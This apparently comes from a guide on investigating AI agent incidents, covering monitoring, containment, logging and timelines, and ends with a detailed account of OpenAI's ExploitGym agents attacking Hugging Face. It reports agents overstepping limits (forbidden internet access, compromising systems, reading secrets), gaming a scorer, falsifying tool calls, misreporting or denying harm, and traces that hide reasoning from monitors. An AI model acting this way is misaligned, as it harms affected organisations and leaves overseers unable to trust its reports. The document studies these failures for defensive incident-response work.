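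Agents can also affect each other through channels that nobody assigned to them. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Wang and colleagues tested how such coordination begins. They started 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own closed container on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because they lacked a decryption key, which, according to a note they received, had gone to another agent by mistake. The configuration listed a message board, but the agents had no instructions for or against using it.

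Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for help, the first 62 seconds after the run began. All 35 read other agents' posts. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Those 70 include agents that had their key, so the fair comparison is 11 of 70 against 0 of 70. Chance would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 10,000.

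In a larger run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway, so the rule was not a reliable barrier. That run also included a sentence about scoring that may have added pressure, so the result doesn't show that the rule encouraged posting. The experiment is also limited because none of the 233 agents that held a key in these runs opened the board, so no key changed hands and no harm spread. It does support leaving out shared services that the agents don't need, a precaution similar to limiting reach.

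### How people find out

AI providers usually monitor their systems in layers. As Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast filters check inputs and outputs as they occur, slower and more thorough classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns that both missed. Only the fast filters can stop an action that takes seconds, but the slower layers can prevent the next one or catch harm that builds up over days.

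Automatic monitoring misses many incidents, even at well-equipped companies. Chen and colleagues examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, such as the one that hosts OpenAI's models. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors also raised more false alarms in the AI services than in the others.

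| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor-reported incidents that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to bring an incident under control, in relative units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The services were young, and nearly half were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Such tools detect a server that stops responding, but not a model that promptly returns nonsense, and users were often the ones who reported bad answers. The figures cover services that host models, not agents that use tools. They are also almost three years old and may understate how well today's monitoring works. But an agent's harmful action can be even harder for a monitor to detect than a bad answer,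 since a deletion with a valid key is a successful request.

Incidents detected by monitors took less time to bring under control than those reported by people. One reason is that an automatic alert often identifies the failing service and links to instructions for fixing it. The timing of an alert also matters. One monitor at Microsoft raised an alarm when more than 4% of requests had failed over the past 60 minutes. This rule is reasonable for a struggling cloud service but of little use against an agent that can delete a project in 103 seconds.

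Making monitors more sensitive leads to alert fatigue, in which people see so many false alarms that they stop treating alerts as urgent. The problem is worst when real incidents are rare. For example, suppose a monitor flags 90% of dangerous agent sessions and 1% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 10,000 sessions were dangerous, it would raise 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about eleven in twelve alerts would be false.

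O'Brien and colleagues propose a graded response, in which weak evidence is enough for a mild measure and only strong evidence triggers a shutdown. For an agent, a mild measure could be to pause before a bulk deletion and ask a person. Many more false alarms are acceptable for a pause than for a shutdown, because a needless pause takes a few minutes and a missed deletion can destroy a database. Pauses should still be limited, because a person who has to approve forty harmless deletions a day may approve the next one without reading the request.

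User reports are slower, but they cover harm that leaves no trace in a company's own systems. Sidhu and colleagues point out that they are the only source for some incidents, especially when the effects are spread over many people. The signs may also be spread over several companies, such as the model's developer, the cloud provider and the business that runs the agent, so that no single company sees them all. Detection therefore includes a reporting address that someone reads even at night, as well as classifiers.

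An agent's closing message is a poor way to find out whether it caused harm. Wang and colleagues examined test sessions that had ended in harm and found that agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of their final message or denied it in 77 of 136 sessions. Agents running GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A program that counts the files or rows before and after a task would be more reliable.

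### Containing the damage

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment from remediation, which fixes the cause of an incident and can take much longer. They wrote for companies that offer a model to customers, but the distinction is also useful to a business whose agent is damaging its systems. The business's staff should stop the run, revoke the agent's credentials, isolate the affected systems, take a snapshot before repairing anything, check the backups and warn the people affected. A team can do several of these at once, but someone working alone should follow this order.

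To stop the run, somebody has to end the agent's process from outside. A message telling the agent to stop is only more input for the model, and Yue's agent kept issuing deletion commands while she typed such messages. Ending the process may not be enough, because a script the agent started can keep running and a scheduler may start the agent again. An abrupt stop can leave a change half finished, such as a database with only some of its records in a new format, but this is usually easier to repair than a completed deletion. Waiting for permission is a worse mistake than stopping the agent abruptly. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, the security team shuts down a model while the chief executive is asleep, because its written plan allows this.

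Revoking credentials is necessary because other processes, or other copies of the agent, may still hold them. If each agent has its own key, revoking one affects nothing else, but revoking a shared key may also stop the payment system. Staff then have to choose between a certain outage and possible further damage, and the outage is usually the better choice while the damage is still growing. Changing passwords and revoking the keys the agent was given may not be enough, because some services accept an existing session for hours after a password change, and the agent may have found other keys, like the agent that searched its user's computer for production secrets. The list of keys to revoke should therefore include every key the agent could read.

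Isolation means disconnecting the affected systems from everything else. This protects other systems but may also cut off customers, some of whom may depend on the service for emergency or medical work. O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallback systems for these customers in advance. They also list measures short of a full shutdown, such as blocking certain users, removing a feature or prohibiting high-stakes uses. Narrower measures cause less disruption but are more likely to miss part of the problem. A likely mistake is to isolate only the machine where the harm appeared while others run the same agent with the same configuration. Disconnecting a machine is better than switching it off, because switching it off erases whatever is in its memory.

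The snapshot is a copy of the affected systems in their damaged state. It preserves the evidence and gives staff something to return to if the repair fails. Taking it keeps the service down for longer, so people will be tempted to skip it. Chen and colleagues found that 15.2% of fixes for serious incidents were rollbacks. Engineers like rollbacks because they are quick, but a rollback can overwrite the state that an investigator needs. Another reason to wait after a deletion is that new data written to the disk may overwrite files that a specialist could have recovered. The snapshot should be stored in an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

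Before restoring the system, staff should check that a backup exists, predates the error and works, preferably by doing a trial restore on a separate machine. They should also pause automatic backups, because the next one may overwrite the last good copy with damaged data. Restoring an older backup loses more work than restoring the newest, but the newest may already contain the error, particularly if the agent had been making bad changes for days before anyone noticed. The agent should have no part in this step. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible when it was not, and an agent that wrongly reported that a backup was good could do more harm.

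Warnings should go first to the people who can still prevent harm. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical customers before other businesses and individual users, so that they can switch to a fallback. Anyone whose password or key the agent has exposed should also hear within minutes, even while responders are still isolating systems. An early warning may be wrong or alarm people unnecessarily, but waiting to understand the cause may leave a stranger able to use a key for days when its owner could have replaced it in a minute.

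## Saving the evidence

The snapshot from the containment stage preserves the damaged systems, but it doesn't show what input the agent's model had received before it acted or how the scaffolding passed on its commands. Ezell and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that investigators need: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Each helps identify different causes, which may lie in the agent's design, its circumstances or how it handled the task.

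### What each body of evidence can establish

An activity log records every input and output of the model, the scaffolding and the tools. It is the best evidence of prompt injection, because planted text has to enter the model's input before the model can follow it. If the complete input contains no such text, investigators can rule out injection. The log can also show whether an agent still had an instruction when it disobeyed. In the case of Yue's emails, the input after compaction would show whether her order to wait was still there. The scaffolding needs its own log, since it may have cut off an error message or garbled a command on the way to the tool.

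System documentation covers how the developer trained and built the agent, and a change log dates every later change. If the harm began before an update, the update cannot have caused it. It is harder to confirm that an update did cause harm, even for the developer. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter users. OpenAI knew what it had changed, but could say only that changes that had each looked beneficial on their own "may have played a part" when combined. Investigators may therefore also need access to the version of the model and scaffolding involved in the incident to test an explanation.

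Tool information includes what a tool can do, which data it can reach, its version and its state at the time. It can confirm that a tool failed, that its instructions were misleading or that it gave the agent more access than the task required. Investigators sometimes need both tool information and the activity log. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the wallet's documentation and its exact reply to the balance query could show whether the agent had confused two units, while the model's input would show whether the earlier gift was missing from it. Tool records can also fill gaps in the log. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which do not show that somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

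This table condenses the one by Ezell and colleagues and adds their advice on what to report.

| Evidence | Causes it helps identify | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions, scaffolding logs | Design | Redacted extracts | Full text |
| User's prompts, web pages and other outside material | Circumstances | Redacted extracts | Full text, with times and session identifiers |
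| Reasoning traces, responses and actions | All three | Parts without sensitive data | Full text |
| System documentation | Design | Links to public documents, exact model and system version | Training details, change logs, scaffolding code |
| Settings and access to the model | All three, mainly by rebuilding the incident | Harmless settings, such as the random seed | Use of the same version, on site if necessary |
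| Tool information | Circumstances | Name, version, abilities, access requirements | Calls attempted, data returned, errors, state before and after |

The division protects personal data and trade secrets, but it prevents the public from checking some explanations. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public advisories that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email or block the disclosure, but not whether the model had confused the hidden instructions with the user's request or had distinguished the two and complied anyway. Without the change log, they also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

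### A log of one deletion

In this invented example, the owner of a web shop asks an agent to delete old test orders, and the agent deletes real ones.

| Field | Entry | What investigators could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | Whether the deletion came before or after another event, such as a change of settings |
| Run identifier | run-7f3a, step 41 | Which copy of the agent acted, and what it had done earlier |
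| Model version | model-2026-10-02 | Whether a recent update could be responsible, and which version to use in a rebuild |
| Prompt source | Owner's request to "delete the old test orders"; support ticket 882, read at step 40 | Whether the command could have come from planted text |
| Command | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created < '2026-11-01'`, on database shop-live | Whether the agent chose the wrong database, the wrong records or both |
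| Credential | Key "shop-admin", issued to the payment service | Why the database accepted the command, and which key to revoke |
| Tool response | 18,204 rows deleted | Whether the command succeeded, and what the model could learn from the result |
| State before | 18,391 orders | How many orders the shop lost |
| State after | 187 orders | Whether this command accounts for the whole loss |

Investigators can also check the fields against each other. The command deleted 18,204 of the 18,391 orders, and the remaining 187 are all still there, so the command explains the whole loss. If only 150 orders remained, investigators would have to look for something else that had deleted the other 37. Separately, they need to find out why the agent had the payment service's key, which it didn't need for tidying up test orders.

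A log has to record the whole command. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details that determine the effect, such as an email's recipient. In the shop, such a log would show a deletion but not which database it affected. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds the person who authorised the action and the result of any policy check. It also favours writing each entry as the event happens, because a record reconstructed at the end of the job depends on what has survived until then.

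A missing record doesn't prove that an event didn't happen. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a company requires a person to approve certain emails. No surviving record shows that anyone approved one of them, but the company has lost the approval server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao calls the case "undecidable", and an investigator who reported a violation would be guessing.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

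Asking the agent is an unreliable way to fill such gaps. Replit's agent misinformed Lemkin about the rollback, and larger samples show that misreporting is common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents running 12 models sets of files to review and asked them to report what they had covered. The files fitted within each model's input limit, and a file counted as read if the agent had read even one line of it. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

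The report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs, with 52.8% falsely claiming a complete review and the rest not mentioning the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed completeness also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Nobody had told the agents to hide anything. The test only compares the report with the recorded tool calls, so it requires no assumption about intent.

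Reports from ordinary work are better but still unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate collection of claims that agents withdrew after a challenge, 69% overstated success. One agent wrote that its change ensured that a database's tables existed, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them because each began with a comment.

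Even an accurate report leaves out most of what happened. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with 355,942 tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. They also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from it, so a report may be least reliable when something unplanned has happened.

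A second model can help check a report, but investigators should not rely on its verdict alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether logs supported agents' claims, and compared its verdicts with a human reader's on 99 claims. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims the reader found unsupported. Yang and colleagues did much better with a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model given a simple request.

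### What a reasoning trace can show

A reasoning trace has one advantage over a final report, which is that the model writes it before acting. It may contain a plan or a mistaken assumption that appears nowhere else. But it is still text that the model produced, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can misrepresent what drove an answer:

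- the model settles on an answer early, and the trace supplies a justification for it;
- the model needs the extra computation that writing a trace allows, but the words do not reflect that computation;
- the trace carries hidden information in its choice or order of words.

Researchers can test for unmentioned influences by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. A test published in 2025, using the same kinds of hint, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

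These rates limit what investigators can infer when a trace doesn't mention something. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that planted text caused a deletion, and that the trace would mention the text 60% of the time if it had. If the trace doesn't mention it, the chance that the text caused the deletion falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. If the trace would mention it only 25% of the time, that chance falls only to about 43%.

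The hint tests have limits. They use multiple-choice questions, which are unlike long tasks with tools, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in leading models even without planted hints, though less often in models that write a long trace before answering.

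Newer models may make traces less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its trace and has more control over what it writes there. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found the model less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests, so investigators often cannot look up how far to trust a particular model's traces.

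Traces are still worth saving because they are a better source of leads than final answers. In Young's keyword analysis, about 87.5% of traces contained an acknowledgment of the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI has also said that monitoring traces would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

Investigators should decide what happened from the state of the systems and use the trace only to suggest causes. In the shop example, the database's records establish the deletion. If the trace contains "this is the test copy", investigators can search the model's input for the source of the error, perhaps a mislabelled settings file. The sentence in the trace is only a lead unless they find such a source, which would give them an explanation they can test.

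Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. They separate links that the software running the agent recorded, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared, which they consider the weakest. The order of events in a log does not establish a link either. The agent read ticket 882 just before it deleted the orders, but the ticket may have had nothing to do with the deletion.

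### Logs that an agent could alter

An agent with broad access may be able to change its own log, or delete it by accident along with everything else on the disk. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. But the chain protects only what the software wrote down. In one experiment Zhao describes, a hash chain on the log kept by an agent's own software detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

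Suppose an agent needs approval for every email, and its log lists two approved emails. It may have sent only those two, or also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would look the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own that the agent followed the rule. A separate log from the mail server would include the third email. Investigators can prove a breach from a single unapproved email if the record of approvals is complete, but they need a record of every email to prove that there was no breach.

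The most useful second record of an agent's actions comes from a system that the actions must pass through and the agent cannot control, such as a mail server, a bank or a database. Investigators should compare this record with the agent's own log to find actions that the log omits and entries for actions that never took place. Separate credentials for people and agents make this easier, because an extra email from a shared account could have come from either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier.

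An outside investigator may also need protection against the company altering its log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a company's append-only log still requires trust in the company. The company could rewrite the whole chain and compute new fingerprints. To guard against this, it can regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an independent timestamping service or a public register.

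### Who holds the evidence, and for how long

The company running an agent often has only part of the evidence. The model's developer may hold the raw reasoning trace and the training records, the tool's provider has its server logs, and the user knows what software and permissions the computer had. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of reasoning traces. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary or no trace, depending on the setting, and omitted the trace by default for some of its most advanced models. A summary adds another layer of interpretation, so a full trace is worth requesting even if it is hard to read.

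Time limits on stored records make these requests urgent. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Such terms change, so a business should check its own contract before an incident. Under a 30-day limit, the developer would have deleted its records five months before the user with the oversized database discovered the $2,400 bill.

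Under a zero-retention contract, the developer keeps no logs, which protects confidential data from a leak at the developer but leaves the customer's log as the only copy. If the customer also receives only summaries, the full trace may not exist anywhere by the time an investigator asks for it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and setting longer periods from the start for agents that handle money or users' accounts. A business with a zero-retention contract should keep its own complete log for any agent that can make payments or delete data.

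That log will contain personal data, and perhaps passwords. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues note that people can sometimes be identified anyway. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to delete personal content without invalidating the log. The system encrypts prompts and other content and stores them separately from the fingerprints and decisions that make up the hash chain. After the retention period, it erases the content and logs the erasure, and the chain can still be verified. But investigators can then no longer read what the agent read, so the company has to suspend erasure as soon as it suspects an incident.

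Running the agent again cannot replace a lost log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that models can give different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and that a service's behaviour can change between versions that share a name. Investigators should record the model's dated version and settings for later tests, but the original inputs and outputs are the only direct record of the run that caused the harm.

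### Logging standards and the EU's AI Act

Existing tools record much of this information but do little to show that nobody has changed it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no mention of tamper-evident or signed records in the descriptions of the monitoring systems it reviewed. According to Zhao, the international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft in September 2026, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

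The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. This requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether an agent is covered depends on its use, so many coding agents may fall outside the rule even if they can delete a company's database.

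Zhao points out that Article 12 also does not specify which records are needed to answer a particular question. A system could log every session and still omit the credential used or the state of the database before a command. Companies that use high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months. Grepture, a software vendor, warns on its blog that companies cannot recreate records they never made, and advises them to start logging well before the deadline.

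## Building the timeline

A timeline puts the saved evidence in order. Investigators need one before they look for causes, because a cause has to come before its effect. The timeline also shows which part of the response was slow. If a company took a week to notice the incident, it needs better monitoring, but if most of the delay came between noticing the incident and stopping the agent, the problem lies in how the company makes decisions.

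### Ten moments and the intervals between them

| Moment | What it means | What the wait since the previous moment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard introduced | Somebody creates the condition that later makes an ordinary action harmful | – |
| First abnormal action | The agent does something outside its task | Reviews that could have found the hazard early |
| First harm | Somebody loses data, money or control of a system | How much warning the agent's behaviour gave |
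| First signal | A monitor, a user or an outsider notices something wrong | Monitoring |
| First human look | A person examines the signal | Staffing, and whether people still take alerts seriously |
| Decision to stop | Somebody with the authority to do so decides to end the run | Judgement, written criteria and access to decision-makers |
| Containment | The damage can no longer grow | Tools for stopping agents and revoking credentials |
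| Recovery | Systems and data are back in use | Backups and fallback systems |
| Notice to those affected | The people harmed, or at risk, hear about it | Contact lists, and readiness to share uncertain findings |
| Public disclosure | Everyone else can learn from it | Willingness to publish |

These moments can come in a different order. Ideally the first signal comes before the first harm, and the time between them is how long the company had to prevent the harm. The company should also warn people who can still protect themselves before containment is complete. Some moments are missing from the agent's log. In the Replit case, the shared database was in place before Lemkin typed his first request, so a timeline that began with the deletion would leave out the hazard.

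### Rules for the entries

All entries should use one clock, usually UTC. In the invented web shop, the agent deleted the orders at 02:14:07 UTC, just after reading ticket 882. Suppose the ticket system uses Berlin time and records an edit to that ticket at 03:12. An investigator who forgot to convert the time would place the edit about an hour after the deletion and rule it out as a cause. Converted to UTC, the edit time is 02:12, about two minutes before the deletion. But if the ticket system's clock was three minutes slow, the edit happened at 02:15, after the deletion. Investigators should therefore record each machine's clock error as well as its time zone.

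Every timeline entry needs a source, because accounts can disagree even about simple facts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates Hugging Face's detailed report to 27 July 2026, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives 29 July. An update that OpenAI (2026) posted on 28 July already links to the report, so 27 July is more likely. An investigator who had noted only one date, without its source, could not have checked it.

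Each date should also carry a label: known, estimated or unknown. An estimate needs a range or an explanation of how the investigator reached it, and an unknown date should stay in the timeline as a visible gap. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* uses similar labels for claims and adds "corrected" for claims that a later, dated statement has changed. For example, Hugging Face corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. The whole recovered campaign took about four and a half days, but the part inside Hugging Face's systems took about two and a half. Without a dated correction, readers would find two durations and not know which to believe.

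Logs record events but rarely decisions, and a decision to let something continue is the least likely to be recorded. Investigators have to reconstruct decisions from messages, meeting notes and interviews, preferably within days, before people's knowledge of the outcome changes their memories. The timeline entry for each decision should state who made it, what they knew, which alternatives they considered and why they chose as they did.

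The timeline should have separate columns for what people knew at the time and what investigators learned later. Otherwise, a faint warning looks obvious in hindsight. Each entry about what people knew should name the person or team, since "the company knew" may mean that one team knew and never told the others.

Finally, each field needs a definition. The European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents has a field for the incident's end date but doesn't define it. Suppose an agent starts deleting a clinic's records on Monday, staff revoke its key on Tuesday, and the records are restored on Friday. One company could use Tuesday as the end date and report a two-day incident, while another could use Friday and report a five-day incident. A regulator comparing the two reports would see a difference in duration that came only from how the companies interpreted the field.

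### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to August 2026

These rules matter most when an incident lasts weeks and several organisations each hold part of the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model exploits software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended the agents to work in isolation.

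Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they attribute about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as their review.

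| Date (UTC) | Event | What people knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent posts the first known message to other agents | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed |
| About 26 May | Staff notice odd activity: agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | One internal team knew |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff investigate but do not stop the run | Responders knew that agents were using a message board |
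| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI makes a partial fix | Leaders of incident response did not know about the board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | OpenAI was unaware; Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Neither company knew whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | Staff saw unusual activity in their own network |
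| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the runs | They had linked the activity to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies find the link | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public learns of it |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public learns of the warnings in May and June |

The agent that posted on 12 May needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on an internal server that all the agents used: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own, so the server gradually became a message board. The note on its own looks like a harmless request for help. The activity that staff saw about two weeks later was more serious because it included forbidden internet access. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026)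 adds, from a talk by OpenAI staff, that on 11 June the company began training the research model that later led the attack, and gave it access to the same server.

The 27 June alert was for suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server. On 5 July responders took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A replacement was running by 01:16 on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the replacement went live, agents had reached the internet again.

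How quickly Hugging Face noticed the attack is uncertain. In OpenAI's table, agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July. Detection therefore took less than two days and ten hours. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity or connected them. The attack ran from Saturday to Monday, and in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) Hugging Face promises alerts that reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

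OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. A timeline entry reading "OpenAI contacts the victim" would be true but misleading, because OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

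### Reconstructing thousands of actions

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions, 44% of them from 11 July. According to the part of its report reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators matched the agents' own logs, found on an outside machine, with the company's records. Hugging Face could recover only some of the agents' logs, so its total is a minimum.

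Hugging Face had too many actions to sort by hand in a few days, so it first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A business that expects to investigate its agents should choose a model it can run itself and test it before an incident.

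OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, with start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. Their graphs show how activity rose and fell, but the estimates may be too rough to show which of two actions a few minutes apart came first.

Wijk and colleagues also relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The researchers corrected these errors but expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and although the researchers did not notice it misleading them, they could not rule it out. Using a different developer's model for at least some of the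 checks would have been better.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable. About 7% contained tool calls that the agents had falsified in small experiments, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check the transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale falsification, but note that a successful enough attempt might leave no trace.

The main accounts describe mostly the same events but differ on the motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk's team had seen the agents' messages and reasoning traces, which makes their account more persuasive, although traces are imperfect evidence. A timeline should record that the agents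 accessed five datasets apparently connected with the tests, and list the motive separately as an assessment.

### How the start and end change the verdict

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First message to first partial fix (12 May to 5 July) | 54 days |
| Staff sighting to first partial fix (about 26 May to 5 July) | About 40 days |
| Decision not to stop to first compromise of Hugging Face (27 June to 11 July) | 14 days |
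| First compromise to OpenAI's alert (11 to 19 July) | About 8 days |
| Alert to start of stopping (19 July) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First compromise to OpenAI's disclosure (11 to 21 July) | 10 days |
| Disclosure to technical report (21 July to 26 August) | 36 days |

If the timeline starts on 19 July, OpenAI seems to have responded fairly quickly. The alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Staff began stopping the runs that morning, found the link to Hugging Face the next day and published it the day after. OpenAI's statement of 21 July gives this impression because it says the company's security team found the activity internally and doesn't mention the earlier warnings.

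Even this response was slower than AISI's. Later that month, AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert. The difference mattered because at 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after OpenAI's alert, its agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's own stores.

Counting from 11 July makes detection look like the main failure. Hugging Face had ended the attack almost six days before OpenAI's alert arrived, so stopping the runs did nothing to shorten it.

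A timeline that starts in May leads to a harsher judgement. OpenAI had signals and people examined them, but the information either did not reach those who could have acted on it or did not persuade them. More alerts alone would not have fixed this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises that the company knew in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June alert. However, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board on 6 July, so it is too simple to say that "the company knew".

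The 14 days after 27 June are a better measure of the missed opportunity than the full 54 days, because by that date responders had traced the activity to its source and considered whether to stop it. It would be unfair to count all 54 days as delay, since nobody could have been expected to foresee an attack from one agent's request for a file. OpenAI does concede that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

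Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack. Agents found another way to the internet within two days of the July fix, and they might have done the same after a pause in June. But according to OpenAI's report, the research model had trained while the message board and internet access were available, so an earlier and wider halt would have given it less opportunity to learn to use them. The case for acting in June is therefore strong, although we can't tell from the timeline whether it would have been enough.

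Journalists' figures also depend on which events they count between. Forlini writes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, which is right if one counts from 13 July, when the attack ended, to 20 July. Tom's Hardware counts ten days, from the start of the attack to OpenAI's public statement. But OpenAI told the victim, Hugging Face, directly on 20 July, nine days after the attack started.

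The narrative in OpenAI's report starts on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to reach outside material, but the table starts on 20 April, with the first known case of an agent writing a file of its own to the internal server. The earlier date better fits the definition of a first abnormal action and would make the time to the partial fix 76 days instead of 54. The table gives no date for the hazard, a server through which supposedly isolated agents could see traces of each other's work, so readers can't calculate from it how long OpenAI had to find the problem before an agent did.

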